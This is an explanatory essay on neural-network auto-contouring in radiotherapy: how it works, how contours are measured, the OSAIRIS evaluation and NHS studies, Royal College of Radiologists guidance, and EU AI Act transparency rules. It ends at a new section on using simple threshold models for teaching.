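# Can clinicians question automated contouring in radiotherapy? Explanation, transparency and the catching of errors

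## How automated contouring works and what it means to question it

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming ionising radiation at a tumour while keeping the dose to nearby organs low. About half of all cancer patients receive it at some point (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, 2026), and modern machines deliver the dose with millimetre precision. Treatment planning requires outlines of the tumour region and the healthy organs around it on a scan, and neural network software now draws many of these outlines. A clinician must approve them, usually without an explanation of why the software put a line where it did.

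### From scan to treatment

The patient first has a planning scan, usually by computed tomography (CT). The scan produces a three-dimensional grid of small volume elements called voxels, each with a number for how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. A contour is the outline of an organ or target on that scan. Drawing it is equivalent to labelling every voxel as inside or outside the structure, which computer scientists call segmentation.

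Some contours mark organs at risk, the healthy organs near the tumour that the plan must protect from too high a dose. Others mark targets, starting with the gross tumour volume, which is the tumour visible on the scan. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds tissue that may contain tumour cells and must receive the full dose. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a margin to the CTV for movement and set-up error.

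Who draws which organs varies between hospitals and even within one. Before the Medical University of Vienna adopted contouring software, radiation technologists drew most organs by hand and a radiation oncologist checked them, but physicians drew every organ in the male pelvis themselves (Heilemann, Buschmann and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical Implementation and Evaluation of Auto-Segmentation Tools for Multi-Site Contouring in Radiotherapy*). Where software draws first, its output is an auto-contour until a clinician edits it, and the clinician who approves the contour is responsible for it.

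The contours then set the dose. In inverse planning, a planner states goals for each outlined structure, such as a minimum dose to the PTV and a maximum to the spinal cord, and an optimisation program searches for the beam shapes and intensities that come closest to meeting them. The contours are the program's only information about where the organs are. Staff also use the contours to judge the finished plan, so the dose report leaves out any part of an organ that is missing from its contour. In *Interobserver variability in organ at risk delineation in head and neck cancer*, van der Veen, Gulyban and colleagues (2021) say that an inaccurate organ contour does harm at both steps.

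Treatment usually runs over many sessions. The patient's position may vary slightly between them, but a contouring error stays the same throughout, as *Tumor delineation*, a review of the subject, points out. This applies to manual contours too. In *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate* (Hope, Mundis and colleagues, 2025), on whether software now outperforms clinicians, the side in favour cited a large lung cancer trial for which investigators later redrew the heart contours with AI software. The comparison suggested that inconsistent manual contours had led to a significant underestimate of the dose to the heart.

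### How much experts differ

To call an auto-contour wrong, a clinician needs some idea of the right one, and experts can disagree widely about that. Baier, Koelbl and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk*, gave the same scans of one patient with throat cancer to ten senior radiation oncologists from six institutions, each with at least ten years of experience. The oncologists' PTVs for the tumour and the lower-risk lymph nodes ranged from 687 to 1,098 cubic centimetres. The smaller volume around the tumour that would receive an extra dose ranged from 87 to 659 cubic centimetres.

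The outlined volumes of organs also varied, some much more than others. The brainstem ranged from 20.3 to 29.3 cubic centimetres, the closest agreement in the study. The left inner ear ranged from 0.12 to 2.84 cubic centimetres, because one oncologist outlined the whole surrounding block of bone and another outlined a small central part on two slices. Some of this spread comes from the study's design. Baier and colleagues prescribed no guideline, set-up margin or dose, so the ten participants were to some extent solving different problems. The study also used a single patient, whose tumour the radiology report called hard to delimit, and one such case can't represent all patients.

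Shared rules do reduce variation between clinicians. *Variability in target delineation of cervical carcinoma* describes an earlier experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, in which six oncologists drew the CTV for three patients who had had prostate surgery, then redrew it at least three weeks later using a protocol. The ratio of the largest to the smallest volume fell from 3.7 to 2.0, which is still a large difference. Expertise also helps for some structures. In *E pluribus unum*, a crowdsourced contouring study, experts agreed with one another more closely than non-experts did on every head and neck structure except the larynx, but on only two structures in the breast case. *From Vision to Context*, by Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026), reports that for targets, disagreement between observers is a larger source of geometric uncertainty than patient positioning or organ motion.

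The reference contour, which researchers treat as correct when they measure other contours, is one of several defensible drawings. In the Vienna evaluation, additional physicians' contours in the pelvis and abdomen differed from the reference about as much as the auto-contours did. Van der Veen and colleagues reversed the usual roles, using contours from a clinically validated AI tool trained on international guidelines as the reference to measure how Belgian oncologists' contours varied.

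### How software draws a contour

Older contouring programs use an atlas, a library of perhaps 10 to 30 patients whose organs experts have already outlined. The program compares the new scan with a stored one and computes a deformation, which assigns each point of the stored scan a new position so that the two images match. It then applies the same deformation to the stored outlines to produce the new patient's contours. *A semi‐automated workflow for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling* describes one product that selects the best match in the library, judged by the overlap of dense voxels, and another that deforms every stored patient onto the new scan and combines the resulting outlines largely by majority vote.

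The method depends on the new patient resembling the stored ones. It works well where anatomy varies little between people, as in the brain, and poorly after surgery or beside a large tumour. Its advantage is that a clinician who doubts a contour can trace its source, at least when it comes from a single stored patient. They can open that patient's scan and see, for example, that the bladder was much fuller.

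Most current programs use the U-Net, a neural network design from 2015, or a descendant such as nnU-Net, which Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018) built to adapt its settings to each new dataset. The input is the scan's grid of voxel values. The first layer slides a small filter, often three voxels wide, across the scan, and at each position it multiplies the values under the filter by a set of weights and adds the results. The layer applies many such filters, and one may respond to a vertical edge while another responds to a change from fat to muscle. The network then shrinks the grid, commonly by keeping only the largest value from each block of neighbours. The next filters are no wider, but they cover more of the body because the grid is coarser.

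This first half of the network is the encoder. *Evaluation Exploration of Atlas-Based and Deep Learning-Based Automatic Contouring for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* describes a commercial program whose encoder has five stages. The features from the last stage reflect much of the surrounding anatomy but have lost exact position. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again stage by stage. At each stage, a skip connection copies across fine detail from the encoder stage of matching resolution, so the decoder can combine coarse information (a bladder lies roughly here) with the precise location of edges.

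The program gives each voxel a score *z* for each structure. The function *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the voxel belongs to the structure. A score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −1 becomes 0.27. The program keeps every voxel above a threshold, typically 0.5, and traces the edge of the resulting region. The clinician normally sees only this edge, so a voxel at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99.

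The network's weights are set by training. The network contours scans that already have reference contours, a loss function measures the mismatch, and the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. These steps are repeated many times. Nobody writes a rule for where the rectum ends, and whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights, which can number in the millions. This is why people call such a model a black box.

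In return, clinics get better contours. Gibbons, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical evaluation of deep learning and atlas‐based auto‐segmentation*, compared the two methods on 90 patients in New South Wales. The atlases held 15 local patients for each body region, while the vendor had trained its networks on 437 to 698 scans. Radiation therapists who did not know which software had drawn a contour judged 81.7% of the networks' pelvic contours fit for clinical use with minor edits at most, against 28.3% of the atlas's. They took 3.7 minutes to correct the network's contours for a set of pelvic organs, 9.6 minutes to correct the atlas's and 10.7 minutes to draw the contours by hand. Both methods did poorly on the oesophagus, where only 13.3% of the networks' contours were judged fit for use and drawing by hand was slightly quicker than correcting either program's work.

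All of these are organs at risk. Adoption remains limited for targets, and Kombat and colleagues attribute this to the information a network receives. The extent of a CTV depends on the stage of the disease, the routes by which tumour cells spread and local guidelines, none of which the scan records. A network trained on images alone can learn only how image appearance correlated with past contours, and Kombat and colleagues do not expect larger networks or more scans to change that.

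### What the Dice score measures

Developers and hospitals mostly grade contours by the Dice score, a measure of overlap between two contours. For an auto-contour *A* and a reference contour *B* it is

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

that is, twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical contours.

If an auto-contour misses 5 of an organ's 100 cubic centimetres and is otherwise perfect, the shared volume is 95 and the Dice score is 190/195, or about 0.97, which most evaluations would count as excellent. The score does not depend on where the missing 5 cubic centimetres lie. If the organ is roughly a ball, they could form a shell around it half a millimetre thick, which is thinner than a voxel and clinically unimportant. They could also form a cap nearly 8 millimetres deep on the side facing the tumour, where the dose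 is highest, and the optimisation program would then have no instruction to spare that tissue.

A second common measure, the Hausdorff distance, distinguishes these two cases. It is the largest gap between the surfaces, about half a millimetre for the shell and 8 for the cap. But like the Dice score, it doesn't account for the dose, so a cap on the far side of the organ would get the same value. The Dice score also depends on size. Removing the same thin shell from a ball of one cubic centimetre, which is nearer the size of an optic chiasm, lowers the score below 0.9.

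Heilemann and colleagues tested how well measures such as the Dice score predict physicians' ratings of contours. Ten radiation oncologists and residents rated contours from three commercial programs without knowing which program had produced them. For organs that the software handled well or fairly well, the correlation between Dice score and rating was only 0.01 to 0.19. It was substantial only for some programs, on the organs they handled worst, such as the bowel and stomach. One program's contours of the optic chiasm had a Dice score below 0.7, yet physicians gave them top ratings. Hospitals can therefore use a vendor's advertised Dice scores to rule out a bad product, but oncologists can learn very little from them about the quality of an individual contour.

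### What a clinician may ask, and do

A clinician who doubts an auto-contour may want to know whether it is right for this patient, what data the developers trained the software on and for what purpose, or why the network labelled a particular voxel as it did and what would have changed the label. These questions need different evidence, and people who demand "explainable" software do not always say which they mean.

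The scan, the contouring guideline and the clinical record help clinicians judge whether a contour is right for the patient. How the software works internally is mostly irrelevant to that judgment.

The question about training concerns the data the product learned from. The networks that Gibbons and colleagues tested in Australia had been trained on patients from Groningen and Maastricht. In Vienna, all three programs included the hilum of the kidney, the notch where the vessels enter, while the clinic's own practice left it out. A physician there who saw the hilum inside the contour was looking at a different definition of the organ, applied correctly. The origin of the training data can matter far more than this. Kombat and colleagues report on an image-only network for breast and prostate targets whose Dice score on breast patients fell from 0.81 on internal data to 0.73 in one outside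 group and 0.44 in another. Inspecting one contour cannot reveal such a weakness in advance, but documentation might. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of the European radiotherapy society and the American association of medical physicists, sets out 19 statements on how to develop, validate and report AI models.

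One way to study the computation behind a network's choice of label is to change the input and see how the output changes. *From black box to white coat* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Maastricht, did this with a tumour detection model, varying the size of the tumour step by step to see when the model's answer changed. In contouring, one could check whether the line moves after removing a streak of metal artefact or brightening the tissue next to it. The answer can matter even when the contour is good, because a model may be "right for the wrong reason", as Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) put it in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, and may then fail on a patient for whom that reason doesn't hold.

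To question a system, a clinician must be able to act on a doubt as well as ask about it. There are four ways to act. Editing means moving part of the line and keeping the rest. Rejecting means refusing to use the contour clinically, whatever happens next. Redrawing means clearing the contour and outlining the organ by hand. Reporting means telling the department's physicists or the vendor about the fault, so that somebody can warn other users or correct the software.

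In Vienna, the rules on whether to accept, edit or redraw a contour depend on the organ. Staff may accept the software's contours for some organs, such as the lungs and eyes, after a plausibility check. They should expect to make small edits to others, such as the rectum and heart. For the stomach and bowel, correcting the software's contour may take longer than drawing a new one. Gibbons and colleagues set the threshold for rejecting a contour at 10% of slices needing correction.

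Editing, rejecting or redrawing a contour protects the current patient but does not change the software. Of the four responses, only reporting can help later patients, and there is the least agreement about how it should work. In a debate published by Hope and colleagues, the side in favour of AI envisaged continually retraining the software on clinicians' corrections. Their opponents replied that hospitals lack validated methods for testing a product that keeps changing.

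### Does a contour need an explanation?

There is a good argument that clinicians can question a contour without an explanation of how the software produced it, because the contour and the evidence for it are in the same picture. If the line cuts through the kidney, anyone who knows what a kidney looks like can see the mistake and move the line. It is more natural to ask for reasons when a program labels a scan "malignant", since the physician can't see malignancy the way one sees an edge, and proof may have to wait for a biopsy. Many errors of contouring software are easy to see. Hope and colleagues mention organs in fragments and organs in parts of the body where they do not occur, mistakes that no human would make, and the Vienna team saw bladders and bowels in entirely the wrong place.

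The boundary is often not visible, although the argument assumes that it is. Soft tissues blend into one another on CT, and the edge of a tumour may be ambiguous even to a specialist. The CTV cannot be seen at all, as Buchner and colleagues stress, because clinicians infer it from tumour biology, lymph drainage and the patient's history. An oncologist who compares an automated CTV with the image can confirm that it avoids bone and air, but cannot tell from the image alone whether it includes the right lymph nodes. A reason would be useful here, for instance that the software included a nodal region because the tumour had reached a certain stage, but a network trained on images alone cannot provide one.

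It also assumes that somebody checks the contours carefully. The planning scan that Baier and colleagues used covered 332 millimetres in 83 slices of 4 millimetres each, and they asked for contours of sixteen organs and two targets. In online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff redraw the anatomy at the start of a session to follow its changes, the patient lies on the treatment table while they check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, becomes a danger under such conditions. Staff may let even a clearly visible error through, and an experiment in Essen has measured how much of an error physicians correct.

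Explanations might reduce or increase this bias. Borra and colleagues suggest that a lack of transparency may make it worse. According to the Maastricht thesis, heat maps, which colour the image regions that most influenced a model's output, are hard to interpret and may mislead professionals. Much probably depends on where the explanation leads clinicians to look. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest radiographs, readers whose AI advice came with verifiable explanations switched more often between the advice and the image when the advice was wrong, and spent longer on the original image. This gives some support for using explanations to direct clinicians back to the scan, although the study measured how people looked at images and concerned diagnosis, not contouring.

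### Transparent models and added explanations

Developers have two ways to show what a system's output is based on. They can build a transparent model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few measurements, whose rule for turning input into output a person can follow directly. Or they can keep the complex network and add an explanation, which is information that accompanies an output to show what it is based on, often produced by a separate method applied afterwards. Borra and colleagues see a trade-off, since transparent models often lack the capacity needed for high-dimensional images. Most research has taken the second approach. In a scoping review of 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging, 305 added explanations afterwards and 21 used models that were transparent by design.

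A transparent model's rule is its own explanation, but an explanation added to a model is separate from it and may misdescribe it. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects what the model computed. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) divides faithfulness into completeness, which means the explanation contains enough to work out the output from the input, and soundness, which means that what it contains is true of the model. It also calls for explanations to be unambiguous and compact, so that a human can understand them. These demands conflict for a network with millions of weights, because an explanation that fits on a screen leaves out almost all of the computation. The practical hope is for an explanation that is sound about the part that matters.

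A faithful explanation can also look absurd, and should when the model is flawed. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights the printed text would seem implausible to any radiologist, but it would accurately show what the model uses. The reverse case is more worrying for contouring. A heat map that neatly follows the edge of the prostate looks right to a clinician, but that is no evidence that the network used that edge.

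A critical review of explainable AI in radiotherapy, published in *Physics in Medicine and Biology* in February 2026, distinguishes five purposes for explanations: knowledge discovery, model verification, model improvement, clinical verification, and clinical justification or actionability. In contouring, knowledge discovery would mean learning something new about anatomy or disease from what the network relies on. Developers and physicists verify and improve the model, and might retrain it if they find that it relies on the treatment couch or a scanner artefact. Clinical verification is the oncologist's check of an individual patient's contour. Justification or actionability means having grounds to accept or change the contour and being able to give them to a colleague or a patient. A tool that helps developers examine a thousand scans may be no use to an oncologist who has only a few minutes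 to check one.

The review found that many studies favour explanations that are easy to understand over ones that are faithful to the model, and seldom test explanations with their intended users. An explanation that reads well but may not reflect how the model works could make a wrong contour more convincing. A preliminary survey from 2023, *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, found that clinicians did not necessarily mistrust AI but did consider transparency important. A survey of attitudes can't show whether transparency would help them catch errors. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* describes a kind of study that could, in which people receive the same AI output with and without the explanation, and researchers measure how many errors they detect, how often they rightly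 accept or refuse the AI's advice, and how long they take.

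## OSAIRIS and British practice: what clinicians see and what they answer for

OSAIRIS is an open-source program that outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and in the male pelvis. Staff at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge developed it for their own patients. When evaluating it, they put errors into its contours and counted how many the clinicians removed. Most British departments use commercial products, but the same professional guidance covers both.

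### How a hospital built its own software

The project began as a collaboration between Raj Jena, an oncologist at Addenbrooke's, and Microsoft Research. It took eleven years, according to Cambridge University Health Partners' *OSAIRIS*, and the algorithms were not good enough for hospital use until deep learning arrived around 2015. Microsoft later released the tools from its side of the research, Project InnerEye, as open-source software. Cambridge University Hospitals' *AI cuts waiting times for cancer patients in NHS first* describes how Jena's team used them, with a £500,000 grant from the NHS AI Lab, to train a model on data from former patients who had agreed to contribute.

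The model then had to become a medical device. Jena distinguishes software risk, which engineers tend to concentrate on, from clinical risk. According to the University of Cambridge's undated project page, *OSAIRIS*, the work on clinical risk took more than 18 months. A team at the hospital listed everything that might go wrong, from software faults and data security to misuse and patients with extreme body types, and devised a response to each. The team could not rely on the national assessment of contouring products by NICE, which advises the NHS on new technology, because it excluded tools that hospitals had built themselves on software such as InnerEye.

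The university says clinical use at Addenbrooke's began in October 2020, although *An AI tool to reduce image segmentation*, from its commercial arm, Cambridge Enterprise, gives 2018. The university also says the program handled about 120 patients a month at Addenbrooke's and was in use in Birmingham too.

A hospital that trains its own model knows whose scans went into it and which contouring protocol they followed, while buyers of a commercial product often do not. The hospital can therefore answer a clinician's questions about the training data, but it cannot explain any better than a vendor why the network labelled a particular voxel as bladder. Some of this advantage is lost when a second hospital, with its own scanners and practices, adopts the model.

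### What the clinician sees, and what the evaluation found

OSAIRIS works in the background and does most of the outlining of organs on the scan before the doctor starts planning. The doctor then checks the outlines and edits them where necessary. Neither the trust nor the university describes any display of the model's confidence or any explanation of where it places a line. The doctor can change any part of an outline, but has to find the grounds for doing so in the scan and the patient's record.

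*OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the program as part of its development into a medical device. The program saved clinicians 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate patient and 30.3 minutes (67%) per head and neck patient, so manual contouring must have taken roughly 15 and 45 minutes respectively. The trust's publicity uses a single figure, that specialists plan about two and a half times as fast with OSAIRIS. By the evaluation's figures, contouring was about three times as fast for the head and neck but only about one and a half times as fast for the prostate.

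In the same study, the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two surfaces, predicted clinicians' editing time better than the Dice score did. Its Spearman rank correlation with editing time was 0.70, where 1 would mean that contours with larger gaps always took longer to edit. One plausible reason is that a single deep bulge in the wrong place takes work to remove, even when it adds little to the organ's volume.

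Clinicians who rated contours without knowing their origin did not prefer the gold standard drawn by other clinicians to the AI's. The trust adds that in masked tests doctors could not tell OSAIRIS's work from a colleague's. These results give some indication of typical quality, but they do not rule out the occasional bad contour. If anything, a reviewer has fewer cues that something is wrong when the program's work looks like a competent colleague's.

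The developers called their test of error-catching "Mystery Shopping", after the practice of sending disguised customers into shops. Clinicians editing the contours removed 72% of the inserted errors in head and neck cases and 81% in prostate cases. These percentages depend on how large and conspicuous the inserted errors were, so they are not a general rate of error detection, but they show that clinicians can edit a contour without finding everything wrong with it. Constantinou and colleagues found anchoring bias, in which people's judgments shift towards the first answer they see, and the effect seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

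### Who does the checking

Contouring software has also changed which staff review contours first. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by NHS England, evaluated commercial products in eight radiotherapy departments using the records of 626 patients. Clinical oncologists reviewed every set of manual contours, but they were the first to review AI contours in only 38% of cases. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning the dose, were first in 43% and therapeutic radiographers in 14%.

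First reviewers scored 396 sets of AI contours. They wanted no edits in 15.9%, minor edits in 64.4%, moderate edits in 16.2% and major edits in 3.5%, so about one set in five needed more than minor correction. Breast contours needed the least work, and prostate and head and neck contours the most. In departments with a second review, the second reviewers passed 58% of 184 sets without edits. The first reviewers may already have corrected the faults, or their approval may have made the second reviewers less critical, and the scores alone cannot show which.

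Patients did not start treatment sooner with AI. AI contours were ready on the day of the scan, against a median of four days for manual ones, but clinicians did not review them until sessions that departments had booked in advance. The median time from planning scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. No department switched to AI during the evaluation, so Inverarity and colleagues had to compare different departments and different years. The result is still a reason for caution about the Cambridge trust's headline claim that OSAIRIS cuts waiting times.

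### What staff in five English centres said

Some of the same researchers at King's College London also interviewed staff about the work for *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026). They spoke to 32 people in five regional cancer centres, each with at least 12 months' experience of the tools. Fifteen were radiographers or dosimetrists, nine clinical scientists and eight oncologists. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and the researchers grouped the responses into themes.

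Everyone reported benefits. Staff said drawing organs by hand was tedious, and one oncologist did not think the profession's expertise lay in "drawing around lumps and bumps". They used the time saved for planning, research and outlining tumours, which remained the oncologist's job. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard", in which professionals hand over the first draft of a task but keep the right to correct and approve it, so the software does not threaten their authority.

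Staff felt this goodwill even though they knew the software made mistakes. One oncologist estimated that about 75% of contours needed essentially no changes, about 25% needed adjusting and about 2% needed starting again. Problems arose with patients who had had surgery and with local practices that the software did not allow for. At one centre, where a doctor preferred to treat some patients face down, the program swapped left and right and drew the head of the femur as a small square outside the body. Staff took such mistakes as evidence that the tool was a fairly limited assistant and that they had to stay in charge.

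Obvious mistakes, such as a femur contoured outside the body, remind everyone to check, but they may also give the false impression that the software's errors are easy to spot. The Cambridge clinicians left many errors in place. Interviews cannot establish how well people check, because they record what professionals say about a part of the job on which their standing depends. Two of the five centres also supplied no oncologists.

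Two remarks in the study deserve more attention than the general enthusiasm. Clinicians said they reviewed a contour in exactly the same way whether a colleague or the software had drawn it. Radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists tended to leave accountability for accuracy to the oncologist who would review the contours later. This division of labour is sensible if the oncologist checks everything afresh, but if the oncologist assumes the first reviewer has already done so, nobody may have examined the contour properly.

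The senior staff insisted that newcomers learn to outline by hand before they use the software, because someone who cannot draw an organ is less able to notice when it has been drawn badly. They sounded less anxious about loss of skill than their counterparts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists there, nearly half worried that residents would learn less sectional anatomy.

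### What the Royal College of Radiologists asks

The professional standard in Britain is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), which a group of radiotherapy and AI experts later restated as consensus recommendations in the journal article *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The guidance's first principle is that whoever approves an auto-contour is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. As before the software was introduced, this is usually the clinical oncologist, but a department's protocols under the British regulations on medical radiation may delegate approval to a radiographer or dosimetrist.

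The College expects clinicians to know what a network is for, but not how to build one. The patients in the training scans should resemble those the department treats in age, sex, build, position on the couch and type of scan, and in whether they have had surgery or carry metal implants. The people who contoured those scans should have followed the same protocol as the department. The guidance is weaker on disclosure, where departments "should consider asking" vendors how they trained the system. The College's comparison of products lists unknown training data among the disadvantages of commercial ones, alongside the phrase "black box". So a clinician may have to answer for contours from a product whose training data the department has never seen.

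Each department should then test the product on its own patients and write down the organs and patient groups for which staff may rely on it, along with any exclusions, such as people with artificial hips. The College asks for at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol. A test of that size will reveal an organ that the software generally draws badly, but it can easily miss a rare failure. If a fault affects one patient in a hundred, the chance that it appears in none of 20 randomly chosen cases is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In a department with 120 such patients a month, it would occur about once a month. The College recognises this problem, advises departments to include unusual anatomy in the test, and regards checking by a clinician as the main defence against rare failures.

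For the daily check, the guidance asks reviewers to

- go through each structure on every slice and in all three planes, beginning with the targets and the organs closest to the PTV;
- set the display to the greyscale range that suits the tissue, because the wrong setting can make gas in the bowel look like fat;
- look for the faults that the department found when it tested the product;
- edit only where the change would affect the treatment plan.

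An error of a few millimetres matters a great deal where the dose falls steeply beside an organ, but may be harmless elsewhere. Staff who tidy every contour until it looks hand-drawn lose the time the software saved, with little benefit to the patient.

Auto-contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which hides their errors, and those errors differ from human ones. The College's examples include a lung contour that takes in the windpipe, a spinal cord contour that stops too early, an oesophagus that a neighbouring tumour has pushed aside, missing slices, and a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys fused into one) that the software does not recognise. The College therefore treats reviewing auto-contours as a separate skill from drawing contours, with its own training. The clinicians who told Baeza and colleagues that they reviewed auto-contours in the same way as human ones were not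 following this advice, which matters because a reviewer used to human errors may not think to look for a missing slice.

To counter automation bias, the guidance recommends checklists, dedicated time in job plans, and training on the situations in which the software is unreliable. It also suggests teaching users about "AI reasoning processes" and showing them how uncertain the output is. These two suggestions are the closest it comes to addressing explanation. The College does not ask that a product give a reason for an individual contour, or tell clinicians to refuse a product that gives none. Experienced staff may need to draw some cases by hand to maintain their skill.

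The College also wants monitoring to continue after the contouring software goes into use. An upgrade to the scanner's software can alter the images slightly, and so the contours, and if a fault gradually becomes more common, users may get used to it and stop reporting it. The department should rerun the contouring software on a stored library of cases with known results at least once a year and after any change of imaging system. Staff should also record errors and may pass them to the manufacturer. One London department has gone further and audited the edits to 1,255 patients' contours (Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*).

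### Does the law require an explanation?

The European Union's AI Act does not require every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning, though people often claim it does. The Act does not govern British hospitals, but it matters to companies that sell contouring software in the EU.

The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers products, including medical devices, that already need an outside body's approval under European safety law. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Contouring software belongs to the first group. Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, for example, is a class IIb device under the EU's medical device rules, and devices in that class need an outside body's approval.

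Article 13 requires manufacturers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The instructions must describe any technical means the system has of providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore expect to learn which patients the software suits and how well it performs, but the article does not require the manufacturer to give the oncologist a reason for each line the software draws.

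Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Contouring software meets the last requirement almost by default, because a clinician can always move or delete the line. Helping clinicians understand the system's limits is harder, but a vendor could satisfy much of that requirement with good documentation and training.

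Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, does not cover contouring software. It applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices are classed as high-risk under a separate rule. The right also belongs to the person the decision affects, who in a hospital would be the patient. That person may demand an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Even if the article did cover contouring, a hospital could probably comply by explaining that software drafted the outlines and an oncologist corrected and approved them.

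The device regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada took a similar position in June 2024, when they jointly published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices. They ask manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. This condition matters because a manufacturer may have no account of a network's logic that a clinician could use.

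### Responsibility for an output nobody can explain

Clinicians can reasonably object to this arrangement. If a metal filling distorts the scan and the network misplaces the edge of a salivary gland as a result, the oncologist who approved the contour is responsible for it, even if nothing in the software or its documentation pointed to the cause.

The usual reply is that the oncologist is responsible for the contour, which anyone can inspect, and not for the computation behind it. Oncologists have long approved outlines that radiographers drew, without knowing the radiographers' reasoning. Baeza and colleagues go further and argue that opacity is not a relevant concern here, because a contour describes anatomy and makes no diagnosis, so a professional can judge it by looking at it.

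For organs with visible edges this seems broadly right. But the comparison with a radiographer is a loose one, because an oncologist can ask a radiographer why the line stops where it does, and learns over the years which colleagues are careful. The staff in the King's study were also using the tools for healthy organs. The College's guidance already allows for software that outlines breast, prostate and lymph node targets, and a clinician cannot judge those outlines from their appearance alone.

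The reply also depends on checking being effective, and the Cambridge experiment gives reason to doubt that it always is. Clinicians can fairly be held responsible for errors that a competent person would find with adequate time and training, but much less fairly when the department has allotted no time for review or the vendor has not disclosed that the training scans included nobody with dental metal. The College's demands for protected time, training and a list of known failures are therefore conditions for holding the clinician responsible. They are hardest to meet in online adaptive radiotherapy, where the patient is waiting. One radiographer in the King's study said that the bladder could fill enough in an extra five minutes to move the target away from its position in the new plan.

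An explanation would not necessarily help the oncologist correct the salivary gland contour, since the correction is the same whatever caused the error. Knowing the cause would be more useful to the physicists who run the system. They could stop using it for patients with metal fillings or warn reviewers to check that region first.

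## Simple transparent models as practice for complex ones

A clinician cannot tell from a neural network's weights how a metal filling or a pocket of fluid will change the contours it draws. Trainees could prepare by practising on a contouring method simple enough to follow completely. They would ask why the method labelled a voxel as it did, what would have changed the label and which patients it would fail on. Later they would ask the same questions about a neural network.

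The main advantage of practising on simple models is feedback. A trainee who suspects that a network misplaced a line because of a metal artefact may never learn whether the suspicion was right. With a simple rule, the trainee can work out the cause and check the answer. The simple models would be used only for teaching, so they would not need to be good enough for the clinic, where networks would still draw the contours.

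### A lung contour from a single threshold

CT values follow the Hounsfield scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Healthy lung is mostly air and has a value of about −800, while muscle is about 40. A program can therefore outline the lungs by keeping every voxel below a threshold, say −400. The air around the patient and the gas in the bowel also fall below −400, so the program then groups the kept voxels into connected regions, discards any region that reaches the sides of the image, and keeps the largest region left.

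Every label now has a complete explanation. A voxel at −780 in the middle of the lung is inside the contour because −780 is below −400 and because an unbroken chain of such voxels connects it to the rest of the lung. Its label would change if its value rose by 380. A voxel at the chest wall may contain both lung and muscle, and its value is then an average. If a fraction *f* of it is lung, the value is

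−800*f* + 40(1 − *f*) = 40 − 840*f*,

which is below −400 when *f* is greater than 440/840, or about 0.52. The line therefore runs where voxels are slightly more than half lung.

Anyone who knows the rule can also predict its failures before seeing a scan. Fluid around the lung has a value close to that of water, and a solid tumour has a value close to that of muscle, so the program leaves both out. A round tumour 4 centimetres across, surrounded by lung, would leave a hole of about 34 cubic centimetres. The program also wrongly includes the windpipe, because it is full of air and the airways connect it to the lungs. The Royal College of Radiologists lists this error among its examples of errors in auto-contours. When a network makes it, a reviewer can see the error just as easily but has no comparable explanation of its cause.

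A network's label has an exact cause too, but nobody could follow a full statement of it. Editing the scan and running the network again can show what would change the label, but each run tests only one change. Staff cannot predict a network's failures as they can a simple model's. Depending on what it learned in training, a network may correctly include fluid around the lung, include only part of it or leave it out, and staff can find out which only by testing it on patients who have such fluid.

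With either method, reviewers still need the department's protocol to judge whether the contour is right, however well they understand the program. Some departments deliberately subtract the tumour from the lung when they calculate the lung dose, so for them the hole in the contour is correct.

### What clinicians, departments and developers might learn

The training-ground argument combines separate claims about clinicians, departments and developers, and any of them could be true without the others.

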